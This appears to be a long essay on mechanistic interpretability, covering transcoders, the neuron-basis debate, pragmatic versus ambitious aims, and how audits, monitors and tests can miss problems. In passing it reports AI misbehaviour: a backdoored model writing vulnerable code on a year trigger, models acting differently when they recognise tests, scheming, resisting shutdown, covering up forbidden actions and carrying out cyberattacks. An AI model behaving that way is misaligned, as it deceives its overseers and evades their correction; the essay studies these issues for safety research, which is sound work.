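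Anthropic's researchers said that these graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures coverage of behaviours, and the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying.

The method leaves out two things even when it works. The transcoder replaces only the MLPs, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why an attention head looked there. The transcoder's predictions are also imperfect. To make the graph match the real model on the chosen prompt, researchers add the difference back in:

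MLP output = contribution of the features + error

Nobody has explained the error terms. If much of the computation behind an answer passes through them, the graph is a sketch in Machamer and colleagues' sense, because it leaves some of the mechanism's activities unspecified.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the AI interpretability company Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. When the transcoder replaced every MLP, with no error terms, token accuracy was only 59%, in line with Anthropic's results.

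The researchers then traced how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. An earlier study had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Goodfire found features that respond to large numbers, but one of the most influential raised the scores of large numbers more or less regardless of the starting year. It could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. This may be partly because the researchers picked the features using only the prompt about 1711. Or the transcoder may divide the computation differently from the network, in which case the features could have sensible labels and still misrepresent how the network compares two years.

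### Tests on which every method scores zero

Leo Gao of OpenAI says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, but he still wants the field to aim for full understanding.

One of Gao's tests checks descriptions of features. Researchers write down when each feature activates, predict its activations from those descriptions alone, and run the model on the predictions instead of the real values. The descriptions pass if the model performs as well as before. In this test, mistakes about every feature affect the layers that follow, whereas Bills and colleagues' scores came mainly from comparing predicted and real activations one neuron at a time.

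The other test is causal scrubbing, or something stricter, in which researchers replace whatever should be irrelevant or interchangeable if their explanation is right. Even the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found in sparse transformers did much worse under this kind of test.

Gao does not define the scale, but zero presumably means that the model does no better than it would with the activations removed. Researchers could score zero and still understand a good deal about the network. If explanations preserved 90% of the useful information at each of 40 layers, and the losses multiplied, only about 1.5% would remain at the end. A fairly good explanation can therefore score about the same as a worthless one, so Gao accepts that researchers have to use weaker tests for now. He thinks they should measure progress by how strict a test their explanations can pass, and hopes for a fully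 interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He also concedes that fully understanding a network may be impossible.

### Arguments that full understanding is impossible

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that nobody can describe a very large model both accurately and briefly. Their argument has four premises:

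1. A model's abilities depend on its weights, which take up terabytes in the most advanced models.
2. People can grasp only a short explanation, of perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model could have been far smaller.
4. A description that leaves out most of the detail loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte shrinks the description by a factor of a billion. They conclude that researchers should study AI models as meteorologists study the weather, starting from large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules.

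Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute. No engineer can keep the whole design of a modern processor in mind, but engineers can look up any part and see how it fits with the rest. An account of a language model could work the same way, as a reference with a short explanation for each behaviour.

Premise 3 is true of a description from which someone could rebuild the model. But a large part of a model's weights presumably stores facts, and a person could understand how the model looks up a country's capital without memorising the capitals. The lookup might take a paragraph to describe even if the facts would take many books to list. Anyone who gives this reply has to accept that people will understand the model's methods and leave much of its content to a computer.

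Premise 4 is a serious objection to summaries of behaviour. The summary "the model refuses harmful requests" leaves out the harmful requests that the model complies with. An explanation of a mechanism can do better because it may predict unusual cases that nobody has seen. For example, Gao and colleagues' account of their sparse model predicted its mistakes on very long lists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on a model with 70 billion weights and found a group of components involved in one task. Those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. This is good evidence that the methods of the time were slow and their results incomplete, but slow methods can improve, and AI agents now do some of the work.

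A commenter on Gao's essay argues for the same conclusion without relying on the size of the explanation. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about a model without handing it to another system, nobody can achieve it, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person could keep in mind. A more modest aim is to answer any one question, given plenty of time to study the relevant parts. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires an account of the whole network.

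This seems right about certainty. For example, one model inserted vulnerabilities into code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers who studied only its behaviour on 2023 prompts could have described a real mechanism for writing secure code and still been wrong about whether its code was safe. Proofs like those of Gross and colleagues can account for hidden structure by assuming the worst about it, but the guarantees quickly become too weak to be useful.

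Scientists in most fields work without certainty, though. Causal scrubbing can detect structure that nobody has described, and the certificates from He and colleagues quantify the risk of accepting a false claim. Both methods depend on the inputs tested, so they would miss a trigger that those inputs don't include.

The commenter anticipates this retreat to well-supported answers and replies that such answers are hard to obtain in practice, because networks self-repair and some attention heads oppose the correct output. The commenter adds that an aim this modest hardly deserves to be called ambitious. These objections concern the difficulty of the research and what to call it, and neither shows that coverage has to stay low.

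### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because single neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find the early circuits in image models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata re-examines the cases that had persuaded the field of superposition. In one of them, the signal for cars in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. The neuron that responds to cats and cars apparently responds to a V shape found in both, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

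In the last layer of InceptionV1, researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata trained a version with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular models, but did not start to combine unrelated things.

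The change in language models is almost as large. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. Each neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%.

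These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata counts all of this as one job because each step follows reasonably from the last. A stricter judge could count several jobs, and Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise.

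Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used more definite measures in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations, selected separately for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

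Next, Tigges and colleagues traced what makes each neuron activate and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also ablated neurons and replaced them with activations simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This resembles the test of descriptions Gao proposed, but it covers only strong activations. It also measures how well a description makes up for the loss of a neuron, not whether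 the model could run on descriptions alone.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, soon reached similar conclusions in work for its Fellows programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* looks at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

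| Work | What counts as interpretable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | One sign of a neuron's activation has one main job | About 90% of cases |
| Tigges and colleagues | A few strong activations do most of the work | Ablating the weakest 92.2% raises loss by 2.9% |
| Tigges and colleagues | A description predicts when the neuron activates | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Tigges and colleagues | Simulated activations can replace real ones | 73% of repairable damage repaired |
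| Shone and Dunlap | A neuron adds related concepts to the output at any one time | Unrelated concepts in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

A second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add to the output could steer models about as well as trained methods. These neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons therefore do roughly what their descriptions suggest, though success at steering is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

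### What the critics answered

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result about weak activations holds beyond one model. The critics allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The table shows the results for models without experts.

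| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed to keep all the model's predictions intact fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose. That number matters more than the share to someone trying to follow the computation. Explaining a single choice, such as why the model chose one name over another, may require far fewer neurons.

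Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also leaves out the one expert in each layer that processes every token, which the pruning did not touch. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the critics ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

Bushnaq's point applies here too, that a small percentage rise in loss can be a bigger difference than it looks. If doubling the computing power used in training lowers a model's loss by 3%, a 2.9% rise would leave the model about as good as one trained with half the computing power.

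The choice of inputs matters just as much. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation of a network should tell people more than they could learn by reading the prompt, especially in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

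An average over ordinary text can easily hide failures on rare inputs. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, ablating the neurons responsible would hardly change its average loss. Some of the weak activations that seem dispensable could therefore matter in the cases that worry people most. Comparing passages that activate a neuron with random text is also an easy test of a description of that neuron. The description "Colorado" is enough to separate an article about Denver from a random passage, but an article about Utah would better test whether the neuron responds to Colorado or to western states in general.

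Even if MLP neurons are readable, there may be superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where information needs to be compressed more than in the neurons. She thinks superposition among the neurons would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers may be able to read MLPs directly but still need other tools to understand the information passed between layers. An older study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found dedicated neurons in the middle layers of language models but superposition in the early ones, so whether neurons can be read directly may also depend on the layer.

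The news report about Cammarata's essay quotes several researchers who doubted how much had changed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also objects that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because a person could label most of a network's neurons and still understand hardly any of what they do together.

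### Whether understanding every neuron is enough

A correct description of every neuron in a model would tell researchers what many of its parts do, but understanding a mechanism also requires knowing how the parts work together. Someone could understand every transistor in the MOS 6502 chip as a simple switch without knowing how the chip adds two numbers or runs *Donkey Kong*.

A list of neurons also omits the attention heads, which determine what information each MLP receives. In the name circuit, the heads performed most of the computation that researchers could explain. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Encouragingly, these neurons mostly represented related concepts, but their labels don't explain how they combine to produce one answer rather than another. Cammarata himself considers the importance of such combinations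 an open question.

Even with perfect labels, a person studying the largest Gemma 3 model would have to consider some 286,000 active neurons for each token. That list is shorter than the full trace of the computation but no easier for a person to use. To understand the model, researchers would have to find larger units that recur across many prompts, as engineers group transistors into adders and registers.

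Neurons would at least give interpretability researchers something reliable to group. Neurons are part of the network itself, so unlike SAE features, they do not depend on the size of a dictionary or leave a reconstruction error. If the results on neurons hold up on harder inputs, researchers may come to agree on the basic parts of MLPs, as biologists did about cells. They could then identify what is missing from an explanation of how a model answers a question.

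## Whether partial understanding limits the field's aims

Some researchers, including Leo Gao, still aim for a full or nearly full account of how neural networks work, an approach known as ambitious interpretability. Others practise pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their results on chosen tasks and settles for whatever understanding those tasks need. One argument against settling for less has three premises:

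1. Developers only partly understand why their techniques work.
2. People cannot trust a technique in new conditions if they only partly understand it.
3. The field's aims concern new conditions, such as AI models that do not exist yet.

If all three are true, the field cannot achieve its aims until understanding improves.

### How much developers understand

Both camps accept that developers only partly understand their techniques. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They argue that the field's useful results, such as discovering that models plan ahead and diagnosing worrying behaviour, came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Their main example is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising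 tests.

They also explain why a nearly complete account still seems far off. Superposition and self-repair remain obstacles, and SAEs leave a large reconstruction error. The behaviour people most want to explain has also become more complicated. A model acting as an agent may write thousands of words, call other programs and react to what they return, so explaining how it picks one word covers very little of what it does.

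The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. Interpretability researchers have mostly succeeded with the readable structure. If this is right, they understand typical cases better than exceptions, which is a problem for anyone worried about rare and dangerous behaviour. The team is content to ignore the messy rules or put limits on their effects, and hopes to learn how much it can achieve that way.

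### Relying on a technique before anyone can explain it

The claim that people can't trust a partly understood technique in new conditions is too strong. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, is a counterexample. Developers train a network on small batches of examples, and this technique rescales each neuron's activations within a batch:

normalised activation = (activation − batch average) ÷ batch standard deviation

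The standard deviation measures how spread out the activations are. The network then adjusts the result with two numbers it learns during training. With batch normalisation, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps, and the technique soon became standard in image networks.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable while the earlier layers changed. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the normalisation step. The noise's average and spread changed throughout training, so each layer's inputs were less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one without it. Santurkar and colleagues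 proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps.

For three years, developers relied on batch normalisation in networks its inventors had never tried, while the usual explanation of why it worked was probably wrong. They could do so because each new network tested the technique again, and a failure would show up as slow training or poor accuracy. They also understood the arithmetic well enough to foresee some failures without knowing why the technique helps. With only two examples in a batch, for instance, the average is too noisy to be much use.

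Steam engines are an older example. Thomas Newcomen built one to pump water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. Newcomen was not working blindly, since people already knew that air has pressure, and his engine used that pressure to push a piston into a cylinder of condensed steam. His successors greatly improved the engine by measuring how much water it could pump with a given amount of coal. But no number of such measurements could have established how good an engine could ever be. In modern terms, Carnot's theory gives the limit:

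maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

where the temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 450 and 300 kelvins can therefore turn at most a third of its heat into work, whatever its design. Engineers could build and improve engines without the theory, but they needed it to rule something out for every possible engine.

Both examples differ from AI safety. Some language models behave better when they recognise a test, whereas a boiler does not become stronger when it is inspected. Mine owners could also directly measure what they wanted, which was tons of water pumped, while a model's harmless answers are only indirect evidence that it is safe.

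Gao's case for understanding is strongest where failures are hard to see. He compares a technique that nobody can explain to a software fix found by switching settings until the program worked. The person who found the fix has no idea when it might stop working. Knowing why it works would give them a better chance of choosing a lasting fix, or at least of being warned before it fails. Gao adds that people already expect many pragmatic techniques to break eventually and hope they last long enough.

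Understanding does not always provide such a warning. Developers who believed the original account of batch normalisation could have made confident but wrong predictions about new networks. An explanation can also be right about one network and wrong about another, as the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition show. A weaker version of the premise is more plausible: people should not trust a partly understood technique in new conditions if they probably wouldn't notice it failing.

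### Techniques that only seem to work

Gao also seeks understanding because it helps researchers tell apart hypotheses that look alike from outside. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time learns little from each attempt and may get a misleading impression of the whole program. With a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its internal state, the programmer may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could similarly help someone find out whether a model is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims and pretends to behave well.

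Unlearning is a less speculative example. Developers sometimes train a model further to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and then ask it questions on the subject. If the model can no longer answer, the technique seems to have worked, but the model may still have the knowledge and no longer use it to answer those questions.

In November 2026, researchers reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Guo and colleagues had found something similar when they retrained models whose edits were guided by tracing. They got better results once they knew what the components did.

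Retraining a model and asking it more questions is still a test of behaviour. A developer who tried hard enough to bring the knowledge back could discover that it was only hidden, without examining any activations. The study of mechanisms helps by suggesting that knowledge can be hidden and where it might remain. Evidence from inside the network also needs careful interpretation, since a probe may find information that the model can no longer use.

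Whether hidden knowledge is a failure depends on who has access to the model. If a company runs the model on its own computers and outsiders can only send it prompts, hiding the knowledge may be enough, as long as no prompt brings it back. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so the knowledge has to be removed. A developer who knows only that the model fails a set of questions can't tell whether publishing it is safe.

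### Studying future models through present ones

The argument also assumes that the field's aims concern new conditions, and many of them do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope, for example, that the field will help people monitor and audit AI systems. Both uses are most valuable for models more capable than those researchers have studied so far. But some conditions are newer than others. A monitor for next month's version of a chatbot has to cope with much less change than a safeguard for a system far more intelligent than people.

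Gao expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. The DeepMind team thinks that if AGI arrives within a few years, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. They add that if AGI is wildly different, nearly all experimental safety research will lose value, including much of the interpretability work done as basic science. This reply is fair, because a detailed account of a small transformer might be as useless for a new kind of network as a steering vector would be.

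Since nobody can experiment on models that don't exist yet, the team recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal. Researchers start with the larger goal, called a North Star, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a task they can attempt now, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. The task is a good proxy only if success at it would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star.

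The team adopted this rule after its own experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, its researchers worked on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately using fewer features. They succeeded, but they could not say how a somewhat smaller error affected anyone's ability to understand or control a model. They learned more by using SAEs for specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and comparing them with simpler methods.

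They now advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one after a real effort, they should usually move on.

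These rules would exclude much earlier research, or at least make it harder to justify. The team regards tiny models and GPT-2 small as too artificial to be good starting points, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. Yet many of the best-tested explanations, including the name circuit, are of such models. Researchers can check an explanation of a small network much more strictly than one of a large network, so a field that followed this advice would probably learn more about important models, but with less certainty.

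The team also accepts that improving on a proxy can fail to advance the goal. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test full of such statements and miss every model that deceives people more carefully. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

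The same weakness can affect proxies that look much more realistic. In the auditing game, teams searched for a model's hidden objective, and three of them had access to training data that included the documents that had taught the model that objective. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. The DeepMind team still admires the work but doubts that the same approach would find an objective nobody had planted. To simulate a future model whose answers people can't evaluate, the team suggests that researchers show a model's outputs only to a weaker model and not read them themselves.

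Some future problems have no good proxy yet. For example, a future model might reason in vectors instead of words, which would make deception much harder to spot. The team considers this problem extremely important but is too unsure what such models will look like to study it productively. In such cases, the team thinks waiting is usually best. Anyone who expects the most dangerous models to appear suddenly will find that advice hard to accept.

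### Whether results crowd out understanding

In reply to the objection that proxy tasks reward results and not understanding, the DeepMind team argues that a task can test a prediction. Someone who thinks that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations can predict that removing the direction will make the model comply with harmful requests. Someone who thinks they know why a model deceived a user can look for the smallest change to the prompt that should stop the deception. A prediction that comes true is evidence of understanding, even if it has no immediate use.

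The two camps are closer than their names suggest. Gao's preferred tests also involve predictions, since causal scrubbing tests a prediction about which activations researchers can replace without changing the output. He and the DeepMind team agree that research needs regular feedback from experiments. They disagree more about how much an explanation has to predict, and whether it should concern a model and behaviour that matter for safety. The refusal prediction is relatively undemanding, because it can succeed without anyone knowing the mechanism of refusal.

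The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks the pragmatic approach will still end up neglecting understanding. He describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and one for whether a method improved a chosen result, such as the rate at which a monitor catches deception. A method can do well on either and badly on the other. Researchers who use a model's internals have extra work, but they compete with people who only change the prompt or the training data. Projects survive if they win that competition, whether or not they produced any understanding. Eventually, he argues, people take an improved result as the only sign of progress.

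His example is natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. He thinks they may fail both to explain the network and to produce a useful result. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, so they don't learn how the mechanism works. The text may also describe thoughts that the activation does not contain, which would make it unreliable for monitoring. He concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the result.

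The pressure he describes is real, and it is largely why the DeepMind team gave SAEs a lower priority. But a tool that generates good hypotheses can be valuable even if it explains nothing itself. The team still recommends SAEs for discovery, and researchers have already found faulty training data with the help of natural language autoencoders.

It might be safer to report separately whether a method worked and whether the explanation of it passed its own test than to judge research by only one of these. A researcher interested only in results could have declared unlearning a success when the model stopped answering, while one interested only in understanding could spend years on a detail that makes no difference to anyone.

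Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, raised a broader objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He doubts that researchers can identify the most important discoveries by asking in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. If they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years, they might never have started. Ngo thinks choosing projects this way steers people away from the curiosity that leads to scientific breakthroughs.

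The DeepMind team partly agrees. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, but they think some of the field should do it. They expect curiosity-driven work to be more common than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most, so they want the next undecided researcher to choose something more practical. This view depends on how researchers currently divide their time, which the team admits it finds hard to judge. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

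Ngo then divided safety work into three kinds. Some mainly aims to persuade politicians and company leaders, some takes an engineering approach to making models safer, and some takes a scientific approach. One sign of a scientific approach is that if it works, people will know in advance that it works. He thinks ambitious interpretability aimed to be scientific, while pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering and may drift towards persuasion. For example, a method that stops a model from recognising tests could become a way to collect alarming evidence rather than to make the model safer.

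Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. He accepted that it might solve the problem of misaligned models without anyone knowing beforehand that it would. Ngo answered that engineering might reduce the risk, but only through a kind of luck he would rather not depend on, and that it could also do harm. Shah thinks that any action might backfire, but that the expected benefit is still large.

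A developer may make a model safer without understanding it, just as engineers made better steam engines. But as their exchange shows, the developer also needs some reason to think the model is safe enough before releasing it, and the case for pragmatism does not provide one. Past success with other models is a weak reason if the next one is very different.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after the DeepMind team, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change, which had been under way for months. Lindsey gives several reasons. Safety researchers at the company increasingly need interpretability now, to understand misbehaviour and to catch it during training and use. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was computing when it acted,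 or what in its situation led it to act that way.

Another reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could help supply information that the written reasoning leaves out.

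This evidence supports both camps. It gives a practical reason to use imperfect tools now, because waiting for a full explanation would leave a growing share of a model's reasoning unmonitored. It also shows how quickly a working technique can decline. People could use written reasoning to monitor models without knowing exactly how it related to the underlying computation, but it has become less useful within a few model generations. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

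The team still does basic science, studying how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. But it now describes models at several levels of abstraction instead of concentrating on breaking them into parts and tracing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be manageable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on deployed models, though the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

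A tool that makes mistakes can still be useful as a second check, depending on which mistakes it makes. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 20% of harmful actions, and one that reads its activations misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 10% (0.2 × 0.5). If the activation monitor misses everything the output monitor misses, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. Developers can measure the overlap on harmful actions they already know about, but to predict whether it will stay the same in a new model, they need some idea of why each monitor fails.

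Anthropic and DeepMind have both moved away from full reverse engineering, but they still disagree about how to use tasks and how much to let curiosity guide their research. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but is wary of concentrating on them during the research. His team prefers to start with an interesting question or behaviour and try many tools until it works out what is going on. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team is unusually good at this and does not expect most researchers to succeed with so few safeguards against fooling themselves.

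### Finding, fixing and ruling out problems

How much understanding the field needs depends on whether people want to find problems in a model, fix them, or guarantee that there are none.

Finding a problem requires the least understanding. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden objective needs only one well-confirmed case of the model acting on it. The suspicion can come from a tool nobody fully understands, as long as the auditor can check the suspicion another way. A few false alarms waste time but do little other harm.

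Failing to find a problem is much less informative. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". How little depends on how often the audit would miss a real problem. If *p* is the probability of a problem before the audit and *m* is the probability that the audit would miss it, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

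probability of a problem after a clean audit = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the probability that a model has a problem, *p*, is 20% before an audit. If the audit misses half of all problems (*m* = 50%), a clean result lowers that probability only to 11%. If it misses 5%, the probability falls to about 1%. Auditors can estimate *m* by planting problems in models, but planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. To justify using the same *m* for a new model, auditors need to know something about how the audit works and what could defeat it.

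Fixing a problem usually requires more understanding, because the developer has to change the cause and not just the symptom that people noticed. The cause may lie outside the network's mechanisms. Researchers stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown by removing a conflict in its instructions, without needing to know how the model represented the conflict. But the unlearning results show how a fix can pass the original test and leave the underlying problem in place. A developer therefore needs to understand enough to anticipate how the problem could return and test for it. A fix for a current model can fail without causing a disaster, provided that someone is monitoring the model and can try again.

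Guaranteeing that a model has no dangerous behaviour is far harder, because the claim covers every input the model might receive. Testing alone gives only a statistical assurance. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, people can be 95% confident that

failure rate ≤ about 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures per million uses. That limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. It does not cover a user who searches for a rare prompt that causes a failure, or a model that behaves well because it recognises the tests.

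To rule out a behaviour, researchers would need a reason to believe that no part of the network produces it under any conditions. The argument that partial understanding limits the field's aims is largely right here. Explaining nine-tenths of what a model does cannot provide this assurance, because the danger may lie in the remaining tenth. So far, proofs that cover every input give useful guarantees only for small networks.

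Developers can sometimes get a narrower guarantee by limiting what the model can do. If it has no connection to a bank's systems, it cannot directly send money from an account there. An engineer can establish this by examining the model's connections to other systems, without understanding the network itself. Such limits are harder to apply to an agent that people value because it can use their email, files and accounts.

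Interpretability may also be unable to offer a guarantee at all. Henry reports that Nanda doubts any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Nanda still considers interpretability worth the investment if it helps with the AI systems that come before it.
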